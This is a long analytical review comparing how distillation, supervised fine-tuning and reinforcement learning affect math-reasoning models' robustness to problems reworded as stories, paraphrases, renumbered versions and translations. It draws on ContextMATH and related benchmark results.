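At 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning did as well as distillation on the relative drop. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training with PPO, a rule-based reward, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This training cut the 32B model's relative drop on the AIME 2024 CS stories from 70% to 42%, slightly below the distilled model's 44%. It used no teacher solutions, so a large improvement in the relative drop requires neither imitation nor a stronger teacher. They may still be necessary for high accuracy, since Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 25.4% of those stories and the distilled model solved 39.2%.

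Among the 7B models, however, the first stage of tuning did not reliably improve robustness. Oat-Zero-7B tripled its base model's accuracy on the original AIME 2024 problems, from 10.8% to 32.5%, but accuracy on the CS stories rose only from 1.7% to 2.9%, so the relative drop from originals to stories grew from 85% to 91%. On MATH-500, three of the four zero models were about a third less accurate on the stories than on the originals, compared with 18% for the base. SRL-Zero-7B improved on the originals, from 44.8% to 49.6%, but got worse on the stories, from 36.7% to 33.4%.

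DeepMath-Zero-Math-7B, whose developers also compiled the DeepMath collection that Cao and colleagues used for their supervised runs, did better. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 stories rose from 36.7% to 63.8%, in proportion to its accuracy on the originals, and its relative drop on the AIME 2024 CS stories shrank from 85% to 70%. The starting model also makes a difference. Qwen2.5-7B, the general model without extra mathematical pre-training, lost 31% on the MATH-500 stories, and reinforcement learning reduced the loss to 23% in Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and 20% in DeepMath-Zero-7B.

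### Changed numbers instead of stories

Reinforcement learning from the base model did somewhat better in an independent test. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) replaced constants in competition problems with variables and generated up to five versions of each problem, with new answers where needed. Their strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version, while their loose score is the average over the versions. Weak models can get a very low strict score even if changing the numbers doesn't affect them. For example, a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 3% of the time. The loose score is therefore better for comparing models of different strength.

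By that score, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 39% of its accuracy on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 27% on AIME 2024 and 34% on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero-7B lost 17%, 34% and 8%, so it was more robust than its base on AMC and AIME 2025 but less robust on AIME 2024, as with the CS stories. SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, which Yao and colleagues also compare with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lost a smaller share than that base on all three sets. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-32B, lost 7%, 2% and 14%, while its base lost 18%, 10% and 21%.

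Yao and colleagues conclude more negatively that models trained by reinforcement learning depend on particular numbers. They report an average strict decline of 47.9% for the smaller ones on the AMC problems. But that average includes the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which declined by 94.5%. Without it, the average is 38.5%. The trained models do lose accuracy when the numbers change, some of them a lot, but in most of these comparisons the base model loses a larger share of its accuracy.

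Changing the numbers in a problem tests a narrower skill than turning it into a story. A model can learn a method for a type of problem and apply it to any constants, but still fail to recognise that type in a story about drones. That may be why Oat-Zero-7B looks fairly robust on two of Yao and colleagues' sets but very fragile on the CS stories.

### How large the gain is

Supervised training on a strong teacher's solutions seems to raise accuracy faster than ordinary GRPO. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 7.3% to 14.0% on AIME 2024 and from 8.1% to 10.8% on AIME 2025. Cao and colleagues' supervised run raised the same base model's accuracy from 9.8% to 32.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.1% to 27.9% on AIME 2025. The comparison is rough because the training problems and test settings differed, and the GRPO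 model was not tested on the stories.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, made a closer comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each, and fine-tuned the base model on all 920 solutions, about 15% of which had wrong answers. They tested it against three public models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. DAPO-32B, trained on 17,000 problems, scored 50.6%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained on 57,000, scored 41.9%.

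This is strong evidence that training on a small number of good solutions from a teacher model can outperform a large amount of reinforcement learning on standard problems. But Hu and colleagues tested only standard benchmarks, and their training problems came from earlier years of the same exam, so the result doesn't show how either method affects robustness. The count of 920 problems also excludes the teacher's own training, which was much larger.

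### Long reasoning

The first stage of tuning can teach a model the habit of working through a problem at length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines long reasoning as an extended process in which the model explores several paths, returns to an earlier point when one fails, and finds and corrects its own mistakes. This should help with problems that hide their conditions in a story, because a wrong guess about one condition often leads to a result that does not fit the others.

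Response lengths offer some support. On AIME 2024, answers from Hu and colleagues' base model averaged 1,148 tokens, and those from their distilled model averaged 13,975. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the zero model that matched a distilled model's relative drop on the stories, also learned to write long answers, averaging 10,174 tokens. Long reasoning might therefore be what the two routes have in common. But this evidence comes from only a few 32B models, and the lengths were measured on standard problems, not stories.

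Length alone is probably not the cause. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports experiments that altered the solutions used for fine-tuning. Neither longer responses, nor the typical words of a reasoning model, nor correct steps without a coherent structure was enough to produce good reasoning. Solutions with local errors still worked well if their overall structure was coherent. This fits Hu and colleagues' success with unfiltered solutions and suggests that a student model learns more about how to organise an attempt than about the mathematical facts in it.

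### Answer format

Some of the gain may come from how the model gives its answers rather than from better reasoning, because a base model can lose marks when it never states an answer or states it in a form the checker does not accept. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper behind Oat-Zero, tested base models with several templates, which are the fixed text placed around a question. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 models did best with no template and then always gave an answer.

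A base model's score therefore depends partly on how researchers prompt it. Hu and colleagues used no template for Qwen2.5-32B, because this clearly worked best, and measured 16.8% on AIME 2024. Cao and colleagues measured 11.2% for the same model and exam, and Yao and colleagues measured 8.8%. Sampling settings also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. An artificially low base score makes any first stage of tuning seem more effective.

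Poor formatting makes the relative drop less reliable but doesn't necessarily change its value. If a base model loses a fifth of its correct answers to poor formatting on both versions of a problem, the share of accuracy it keeps on the story version stays the same. Poor formatting would lower this share only if it spoiled a larger fraction of the answers to stories. This is plausible, since a base model might well continue a story instead of answering the problem, but checking would require counting the unanswered problems in both versions.

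Reinforcement learning also trains models to use a particular answer format, which is sometimes the wrong one. DAPO-32B scored 68.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its base model's 70.1%. Hu and colleagues found that every answer in DAPO-32B's training data was a whole number. On one problem, the model correctly derived 3/56 and then converted it to a whole number for its final answer.

### Checking one's own reading

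DeepSeek-R1's solutions might also teach a student model to check that it has understood the question. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) divides the reasoning of R1 and Alibaba's QwQ into four parts: restating the problem in a structured form, exploring approaches, verifying the result and giving the final answer. A model that imitates 50,000 such solutions practises setting out the known information and the goal before solving each problem. But restating an ordinary problem doesn't require translating a story into mathematics, so the habit may only partly transfer to contextual problems.

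Hu and colleagues tested more directly how much a model benefits from reconsidering its work. They prevented their distilled model from writing words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which it had picked up from R1 and which the zero models rarely used. Accuracy fell by 10.9 points on AIME 2024 and 14.9 on AIME 2025, but by only 2.1 on MATH-500. The number of passages where the model monitored its own reasoning, as counted by GPT-4o, fell from 7.6 to 4.6 per AIME 2024 answer. The model sometimes evaded the ban by expressing the same doubts in Chinese. The result suggests that reconsidering matters on hard problems, although banning common words such as "but" could also damage the reasoning in other ways.

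Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Hu and colleagues found that the zero models reconsidered their work far less often than the distilled model, and not much more often than the base model. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B kept as large a share of its accuracy on the CS stories as DeepSeek's distilled 32B model did. Frequent self-checking may therefore raise accuracy on both the original problems and the stories without reducing the relative drop.

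The base models may also have had some of these habits already. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions and reflect on their own answers before any tuning, and warned that these models may not be representative. Cao and colleagues tested only Qwen base models, so the first stage could have a larger or smaller effect on other model families. They included no base models in their separate test of whether models can extract the mathematics from a story, so it is unclear whether the first stage improves this extraction or mainly the solving that follows.

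## What later reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning add

The second half of Cao and colleagues' claim is about models that had already been tuned at least once before their final round of tuning. The ContextMATH results don't always make clear which model each one was tuned from.

### Which model came from which

In their tables, Cao and colleagues use an arrow to mark a model "obtained from the model listed directly above". Taken literally, the arrows would give OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B two different starting models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview in the main table and STILL-3-1.5B-Preview in the full one. They would also mean that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was obtained from OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, although Cao and colleagues write that it came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The arrows make more sense if they mark models that share an ancestor listed somewhere further up.

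On this reading, NVIDIA's four OpenMath-Nemotron models probably all come from a first stage of SFT. The 7B and 32B versions are listed directly below Qwen2.5 base models, and the 1.5B and 14B versions belong to families headed by one. The 14B version is the easiest to mistake for a case of further SFT, because it is listed directly after DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. If it were one, it would count against the claim, since it is more accurate than DeepSeek's model on all five sets of stories. On the AIME 2025 SG stories, it solved 42.5% and DeepSeek's model solved 26.2%.

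Nine models had reinforcement learning after an earlier round of tuning and can be compared with their starting models. An earlier table gives the results for one of them, AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B. The table below gives the changes for the other eight, in percentage points rounded to whole numbers. The developers of the three AReaL models name Qwen3 as the starting model. For the other five, the model names and the order of the table suggest the starting model.

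| Starting model → later model | AIME 2024 (original / SG / CS) | AIME 2025 (original / SG / CS) | MATH-500 (original / SG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepScaleR-1.5B | +13 / +3 / 0 | +11 / +6 / +2 | +6 / +7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → DeepMath-1.5B | +10 / +5 / +4 | +9 / +4 / −1 | +8 / +8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B → STILL-3-1.5B | +10 / −1 / +1 | +5 / +2 / −3 | +2 / +2 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B → DeepMath-Omn-1.5B | 0 / 0 / −1 | +5 / 0 / +1 | 0 / +3 |
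| Eurus-2-7B-SFT → Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | +13 / +10 / +3 | +7 / +3 / +3 | +18 / +19 |
| Qwen3-8B → AReaL-boba-2-8B | 0 / −3 / −1 | +3 / 0 / +1 | +1 / +1 |
| Qwen3-14B → AReaL-boba-2-14B | +3 / +1 / +3 | 0 / +3 / −3 | −1 / +1 |
| Qwen3-32B → AReaL-boba-2-32B | 0 / −3 / +1 | +7 / +1 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

### Three small models with the same parent

Three groups used reinforcement learning to improve DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Researchers at Berkeley produced DeepScaleR, a group at Renmin University of China produced STILL-3, and the developers of the DeepMath problem collection produced DeepMath-1.5B. Over the two AIME exams, these models gained an average of 9.6 points on the original problems, 3.1 on the SG stories and 0.4 on the CS stories. On MATH-500, they gained 5.3 points on the originals and 5.5 on the stories.

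Whether such gains increase the relative drop depends on how much of the new accuracy carries over to the stories. Let $a$ and $b$ be the starting model's accuracy on the originals and the stories, and let $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ be the gains from further training. When $\Delta a$ is positive, the relative drop grows if

$$\frac{\Delta b}{\Delta a} < \frac{b}{a}.$$

The distilled model was 62% as accurate on the AIME SG stories as on the original problems. The average accuracy gain of the three models trained from it was only 32% as large on the stories as on the originals, so the relative drop from originals to stories grew overall.

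The first stage, distillation, did much better by this measure. When DeepSeek distilled its 1.5B model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain on the AIME SG stories was 83% of the gain on the originals. At 7B, the gain on the stories was 70% of the gain on the originals for distillation, and 40% for the reinforcement learning that produced AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B. These comparisons are probably the best support in ContextMATH for the view that a later stage helps less with stories than the first stage does.

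STILL-3 fits the claim best. It gained 10 points on the original AIME 2024 problems but lost about a point on the SG stories, so its relative drop on those stories grew from 29% to 51%. The drop also grew on the other three sets of AIME stories. The evidence from DeepScaleR and DeepMath-1.5B is less clear. Both improved by 3 to 6 points on the SG stories of both exams, but their relative drops on AIME 2024 grew to 44% and 36%, respectively.

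Much of this evidence depends on one score, the distilled model's 20.0% on the AIME 2024 SG stories, which is the baseline for all three comparisons. The model's relative drop of 29% is the smallest of any 1.5B model in the table. If it had solved one problem fewer (16.7%), the relative drop before reinforcement learning would have been 41%. DeepMath-1.5B would then look more robust than its parent, and DeepScaleR about as robust.

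The AIME 2025 results show little sign of harm on SG. The distilled model's relative drop was 51%, and the three later models had drops of 49%, 51% and 54%. The distilled model's accuracy on the stories was 49% of its accuracy on the originals. The gain from reinforcement learning on the stories was 47% of the gain on the originals, so accuracy on the two improved nearly in proportion.

The CS results are weak evidence about models this small. The distilled model solved only 7.1% of the AIME 2024 CS stories and 5.8% of those from AIME 2025, or about two problems in each set. None of the three later models differed from it by much more than one problem. DeepScaleR's relative drop on AIME 2024 was 82%, compared with 75% for the distilled model, but solving about one more story would have made the two drops equal.

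On MATH-500, which has many more problems than AIME, all three models kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy than their parent did. The increase was only one or two points, but the share should have fallen if reinforcement learning had taught these models habits that work only on problems in standard form. The models may have begun to solve harder problems, whose story versions are also harder, and this would explain a loss on AIME but not on MATH-500 at least as well.

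### A stronger starting model

The DeepMath developers also applied reinforcement learning to OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, producing DeepMath-Omn-1.5B. Comparing it with DeepMath-1.5B shows how the same group's training affects two models of the same size but very different starting ability. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B already solved 62.5% of the original AIME 2024 problems, while DeepSeek's distilled model, the starting point for DeepMath-1.5B, solved 28.3%.

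On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised the weaker model's accuracy by 10 points on the original problems, 5 on SG and 4 on CS, but changed the stronger model's by less than a point on all three. The stronger model did gain 5 points on the original AIME 2025 problems but none on the SG stories, and its relative drop grew from 58% to 63%. Cao and colleagues describe this pattern. On MATH-500 the reverse happened, with no gain on the originals and a 3-point gain on the stories, so the relative drop shrank from 20% to 16%.

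A later stage may therefore add little because the first stage was very good. The supervised training behind OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B also did more for story accuracy than reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek's weaker model. NVIDIA's model solved 34.2% of the AIME 2024 SG stories, and the best of the three models in the last section solved 24.6%. On CS the figures were 14.6% and 10.8%. NVIDIA's model looks worse than DeepMath-1.5B when judged by the relative drop on SG (45% against 36%), even though it solves more of the stories.

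### Reinforcement learning after a weak supervised stage

Eurus-2-7B-SFT is the supervised model that did worse than its base on AIME 2024. Its developers used PRIME, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards intermediate steps as well as correct final answers, to produce Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. Accuracy rose from 3.3% to 13.3% on the AIME 2024 SG stories and from 38.5% to 57.6% on the MATH-500 stories.

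The AIME figures are imprecise. Every Eurus AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which suggests that each model gave the same answers on every attempt. In that case, the repeated attempts did not reduce the noise, and the rise on the AIME 2024 SG stories is a change from one solved problem to four. The MATH-500 result is much more reliable. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.3% on the originals and by slightly more on the stories, so the relative drop from originals to stories shrank from 23% to 16%.

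This contradicts the statement that reinforcement learning after a supervised stage does not improve performance on contextual tasks. A reasonable defense would be that the supervised stage failed in this case and reinforcement learning made up for it. But that changes the claim into one about how much a model has left to learn, rather than about the effects of either kind of training in particular.

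The supervised stage may still have been useful. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero, which went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, solved 59.9% of the MATH-500 originals but only 39.7% of the stories, a relative drop of 34%. The version with a supervised stage was 8 points better on the originals and 18 points better on the stories. (On AIME 2024, the two models have identical scores on all three versions.)

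A second pair of models shows a similar difference. SRL-Zero-7B solved 33.4% of the MATH-500 stories, a relative drop of 33%. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-SRL, solved 58.3%, a relative drop of 18%. The names suggest that SRL had a supervised stage before reinforcement learning and SRL-Zero did not. ContextMATH includes no model from between the two stages.

If the versions in each pair otherwise had similar training, supervised examples can prepare a model for reinforcement learning even when they do little to raise its scores by themselves. Comparing Eurus-2-7B-SFT with its base would not show this benefit, and neither stage alone should get credit for it. The cleanest test would run the same reinforcement learning with and without the supervised stage, on the same problems and for the same number of steps.

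### Reinforcement learning on code

The three AReaL-boba-2 models seem to support the claim most consistently, because their accuracy on the stories changed by no more than about 3 points. Over the two AIME exams, the average change in accuracy was less than half a point on both SG and CS, compared with a gain of 2.4 points on the originals.

But inclusionAI, an AI lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained at least two of them, the 8B and 14B versions, for coding instead, according to its release notes, *AReaL v0.3*. InclusionAI's *AReaL-boba-2-RL-Code Dataset* contains the coding problems used for reinforcement learning. An earlier release with a similar name, AReaL-boba, focused on mathematics, according to inclusionAI's *AReaL boba 2 14B Open* (2025). It's less certain what inclusionAI trained the 32B version on.

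The training improved coding performance. In inclusionAI's tests, AReaL-boba-2-8B scored 63.0 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and 40.8 on CodeContests, another programming test. Qwen3-8B scored 58.8 and 31.4. A lack of improvement on mathematical stories is therefore roughly what one would expect, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on mathematics would have the same result.

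The AReaL models are more useful for checking whether further training on one kind of task damages performance on another, and they show no clear sign of such damage. Programming competitions often present their problems as short stories, so the models may have had some practice in extracting a formal problem from a narrative. If they did, it brought no visible benefit on the mathematical stories.

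### The example of further supervised fine-tuning

To examine further SFT, Cao and colleagues compare Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek's model scored about one point higher on the original problems of both AIME exams, but lower on three of the four sets of stories. It solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 SG stories, about 7 points below Qwen3-8B, and scored about 3 points lower on the CS stories of both exams. The two models scored the same on the AIME 2025 SG stories.

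According to DeepSeek's model card, DeepSeek built its model from Qwen3 8B Base, not Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek tuned that base by supervised training on a teacher model's solutions, while Alibaba's tuning included on-policy distillation from larger Qwen3 models.

The table compares the relative drops of the base model and the two models tuned from it. Cao and colleagues tested the base model for their own fine-tuning experiments.

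| Model | AIME 2024, SG (%) | AIME 2024, CS (%) | AIME 2025, SG (%) | AIME 2025, CS (%) | MATH-500, SG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44 | 78 | 41 | 88 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 27 | 47 | 27 | 50 | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 42 | 25 | 45 | 11 |

DeepSeek's training raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 SG stories from 7.5% to 55.0% and reduced the relative drop on every set. The paper uses this training as its example of a later supervised stage that fails, but it was a first supervised stage, and it succeeded. Alibaba's tuning was even more successful on the stories, but the order of the stages can't explain why.

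Part of the difference between the two tuned models may also come from the test conditions. In the figures published for DeepSeek's release, its model scored 86.0% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-8B scored 76.0%. Cao and colleagues measured 75.0% and 73.8%, a drop of 11 points for DeepSeek's model but only about 2 for Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2025, the published advantage of DeepSeek's model likewise shrank from 9 points to about 1. One possible cause is the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, which would penalise DeepSeek's model if it tends to write longer solutions. Some of its failures on the stories could then be unfinished answers instead of misreadings. Counting how many answers reached the limit in each version would show whether they were.

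### A later supervised stage that helped

The full ContextMATH results include one later supervised stage with a known starting point, and it greatly improved performance on the stories. s1.1-32B started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and was then fine-tuned on about 1,000 problems with long worked solutions from a reasoning model.

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 CS stories rose from 5.4% to 38.3%, and the relative drop from the original problems shrank from 65% to 35%. Accuracy on the original problems therefore rose from about 15% to about 59%, and the absolute drop grew from about 10 points to about 21, as it also did after successful first stages. On the MATH-500 stories, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 77.9%, and the relative drop shrank from 23% to 12%.

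The result is close to what DeepSeek achieved by training directly from the base model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 39.2% of the same CS stories and 78.9% of the MATH-500 stories, about one point more than s1.1-32B on each. It was clearly better on the original AIME 2024 problems, at 69.6%, so s1.1-32B kept a larger share of its accuracy on CS. Supervised training still improved robustness when it started from an already tuned model.

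The earlier instruction tuning, by contrast, seems to have made the models less robust on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-32B lost 16% of its accuracy on the stories, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 23%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 18%, and its Instruct version lost 25%. Both Instruct models were far more accurate than their bases on the original problems and the stories, but they improved proportionally less on the stories. The first round of tuning therefore increased the relative drop in both families, and a later supervised round reduced it in one of them, which is the opposite of the order in the claim.

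Cao and colleagues' observation is probably best defended as a claim about the first time a model learns to reason at length. They could argue that s1.1-32B had its first training in long reasoning, whatever tuning came before. This would also explain why DeepSeek's distilled models did so well, since they too learned from long solutions by a reasoning model. But reinforcement learning can also teach a model to reason at length, as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B suggests. ContextMATH has no clear example of a model that learned from long solutions and then had a second round of SFT on such solutions, so its results don't directly support the claim that further SFT adds little.

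### How much of the claim survives

Six of the nine reinforcement learning comparisons involve later training on mathematics (the five listed above the AReaL models in the table, and AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B). Each covers five sets of stories, giving 30 before-and-after results, and accuracy rose in 24 of them. Most of the exceptions are decreases of about one point, and the largest is STILL-3's 3-point drop on the AIME 2025 CS stories. By this measure, the statement that later reinforcement learning doesn't improve contextual performance is wrong for most of the models tested.

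After later reinforcement learning, the relative drop on AIME grew in 15 of 24 comparisons, shrank in 6 and stayed the same in 3. On MATH-500, it shrank in all 6 comparisons. For DeepSeek's distilled models, it shrank in 17 of 20 comparisons with their base models. Later reinforcement learning therefore reduced the relative drop less reliably than distillation on AIME, but not on MATH-500.

The absolute drop on AIME grew in all 24 comparisons, but it also grew in nearly all of the controlled first-stage runs, so this growth does not distinguish the later stage from the first.

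These counts overstate the evidence, because the models all attempted the same stories and three of them share a parent model. The models are also small, with 1.5 billion parameters in four of the six comparisons and 7 billion in the other two. The only later reinforcement learning on larger models in the table is inclusionAI's, and that was at least partly on code. So even where the relative drop grew, ContextMATH gives no good reason to expect the same from reinforcement learning on mathematics in a model of 32 billion parameters or more.

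In small models, reinforcement learning on mathematics after a successful first stage usually raises accuracy on story versions of AIME problems, but by less than one would expect from the gains on the original problems.

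## A second test, with paraphrases and changed numbers

Most of the ContextMATH evidence comes from comparing finished models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, instead saved copies of three models during supervised training and gave each copy the same reworded problems. They also gave these problems to models that Alibaba and DeepSeek had built from the same base models and put through a later stage of training.

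The test uses 100 competition problems: 30 from AIME 2025, 30 from AIME 2026 and 40 from AMC 2023, an easier contest. Each problem has three English paraphrases that keep the numbers and the answer, and three renumbered versions that rearrange the constants so that the same reasoning leads to a different answer. Each is also translated into Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Urdu and Swahili. Every model attempted the original wording 48 times and each of the other 11 versions 16 times, for a total of 224 attempts per problem.

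The 15 models belong to three families, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B. Each family has a base model, three checkpoints (saved copies) from Li and colleagues' own SFT, one for each pass through the training data, and a released model. The two Qwen3 models trained on 45,000 and 90,000 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeekMath-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, too few for many of R1's solutions, so Li and colleagues mixed the ones that fitted with shorter solutions from another collection.

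The released models differ in their last training stage. For *DeepSeekMath-7B-RL*, it was reinforcement learning with GRPO. For Alibaba's small models, it was on-policy distillation, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). These models were first trained on solutions written by larger Qwen3 models, then on their own solutions, with feedback from a teacher model of 32 or 235 billion parameters.

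### Consistency and fragility

Li and colleagues count a paraphrase as solved if at least one of the model's 16 attempts at it is correct. Consistency is the share of problems for which the model solves all three paraphrases. Fragility is the share of solved problems that fail on some paraphrase:

$$\text{fragility} = \frac{\text{any} - \text{all}}{\text{any}},$$

where "any" is the share of problems with at least one solved paraphrase and "all" is the share with three. Suppose a model attempts ten problems. It solves all three paraphrases of five problems, one or two paraphrases of another three, and none of the last two. Its consistency is 50%, and its fragility is 3/8, or 37.5%.

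The table gives the results for the base model, the last SFT checkpoint and the released model. The final column gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in 48 attempts at the original wording.

| Model | All three paraphrases solved (%) | At least one solved (%) | Fragility (%) | Original wording solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26 | 53 | 51 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 58 | 75 | 23 | 76 |
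| Qwen3-4B, released | 84 | 89 | 6 | 90 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 33 | 55 | 40 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 65 | 81 | 20 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B, released | 87 | 90 | 3 | 90 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 5 | 22 | 77 | 22 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, SFT | 21 | 46 | 54 | 48 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, released (RL) | 20 | 45 | 56 | 41 |

The first supervised stage raised consistency in all three families, as Cao and colleagues would expect. The DeepSeekMath result also fits their view of reinforcement learning, since the RL model solved all three paraphrases of 20 problems and the SFT checkpoint solved all three of 21. But the released Qwen3 models were far more consistent than the SFT checkpoints, so a later stage of training can apparently improve consistency a great deal.

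Cao and colleagues mention only further SFT and reinforcement learning, so the Qwen3 results, which involve on-policy distillation, do not directly contradict their claim. But the results are evidence against the more general idea that a model gets most of its robustness from its first stage and that later training mainly makes it dependent on the standard format.

### Reliability and wording

High consistency can come from solving problems more reliably, without any change in how the model handles rewording. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording. It will solve a given paraphrase within 16 attempts 56% of the time and all three paraphrases 18% of the time. Its fragility on a set of such problems would be 81%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 20% for every wording, fragility falls to 8%.

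Li and colleagues ran a control that points to the same problem. They split the 48 attempts at the original wording into three batches of 16 and treated each batch as a paraphrase. Consistency again rose from base to SFT, and further in the released Qwen3 models, even though the wording never changed.

The last column of the table shows that the models solved almost the same share of problems in 48 attempts at the paraphrases as in 48 attempts at the original wording. The two shares differ by at most 5 points in any row, and the share for the paraphrases is higher in three rows and lower in four. Even the base models show no loss from paraphrasing on this measure, so training had almost no loss to repair.

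Allowing many attempts can hide a real drop in accuracy. If rewording cut a model's accuracy on a problem from 30% to 20% per attempt, the model would still almost certainly solve it at least once in 48 attempts. Single-attempt accuracy, which ContextMATH uses, would be a more sensitive measure. But paraphrases are milder than stories because they leave the mathematics explicit, so a model could be perfectly consistent on them and still do badly on ContextMATH.

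### Renumbered and translated problems

Consistency on the renumbered problems also rose from base to SFT in all three families, and it rose again in the released Qwen3 models. The RL version of DeepSeekMath scored 3 points above the SFT checkpoint on the renumbered problems, 1 point below it on the paraphrases and 4 points below it on the unchanged wording. With 100 problems, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

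Li and colleagues also looked for direct signs of memorisation, with little success. They trained each base model on 200 problems for up to 20 passes, then tried to distinguish those problems from 200 it had not trained on, using the probabilities it assigned to correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the results after 20 passes were between 0.54 and 0.65. One of the DeepSeekMath scores was already 0.65 before this training. The method is therefore too weak to show whether an ordinary SFT run, with far fewer passes, leads a model to memorise problems.

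The translations allow a closer comparison with ContextMATH because Li and colleagues report accuracy per attempt for them. They added Swedish, Icelandic and Tamil for this part, making eight languages besides English. Averaging accuracy over the eight and comparing it with accuracy in English gives these relative drops:

| Family | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Released (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 15 | 13 |
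| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 42 | 59 | 49 |

SFT raised accuracy in every language, although the training solutions were mostly in English. But accuracy in English rose faster, so the relative drop did not shrink in any family, and it clearly grew in Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeekMath base model solved only 1.1% of the English problems, so its relative drop means little. The RL version of DeepSeekMath had a smaller relative drop than the SFT checkpoint and was more accurate in seven of the eight languages. The exception was Swahili, where both models scored below 1%.

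Neither half of Cao and colleagues' claim holds for translations. The first supervised stage did not improve robustness, and the models with a later stage did better. But translation also tests how well a model knows each language, which has little to do with extracting mathematics from an English story. The result is mainly a warning that a training stage can improve one kind of robustness and not another.

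### Success within many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether later training, especially reinforcement learning, gives a model new abilities or only helps it find solutions it could already reach in fewer attempts. To test this, Li and colleagues use pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is correct. They pool all 224 attempts at each problem across all its versions. If a gain appears with one attempt but disappears with many, training has only made existing solutions easier to find.

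Every model, including the base models, solved at least 90% of the AMC problems within 224 attempts, so training had little room to increase the share they could solve. The results were different on the 60 AIME problems. Each cell below gives values for the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the released model, in that order.

| Family | AIME, one attempt (%) | AIME, 224 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
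| Qwen3-4B | 2.5 → 22.7 → 55.6 | 47 → 77 → 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.9 → 28.6 → 57.2 | 55 → 83 → 90 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.0 → 1.1 → 1.0 | 15 → 45 → 37 |

Li and colleagues conclude that SFT enabled the models to solve harder problems, and that the later stage extended this ability for Qwen3 but not for DeepSeekMath. The gap between 45% and 37% is only five problems, and it was not statistically significant in their test. The one clear difference between the two DeepSeekMath models was on the AMC problems, where the reinforcement learning model scored 22.8% on a single attempt and the other scored 17.0%.

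Lucky guesses also affect these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program that picked one at random would have about a 20% chance of being right at least once in 224 attempts. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be right by luck. In 48 attempts at the original wording, the DeepSeekMath SFT checkpoint gave an average of 29 different answers per problem, and the RL model gave 10. Some of the SFT checkpoint's lead after 224 attempts could come from this variety.

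As a test of robustness, the pooled score is more lenient than repeated attempts at one wording, because a model gets credit for a problem if it solves any one of the 12 versions. Li and colleagues, however, describe it as stricter. The pooled score measures how much a model can solve, while the consistency measure is the better guide to whether it can still solve a problem when the wording changes.

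### What on-policy distillation added

Li and colleagues' SFT checkpoint and Alibaba's released Qwen3-8B come from the same base model, but Alibaba ran its own first stage, with different problems and teachers. The rise in consistency from 65% to 87% therefore includes any advantage of Alibaba's first stage as well as the effect of on-policy distillation.

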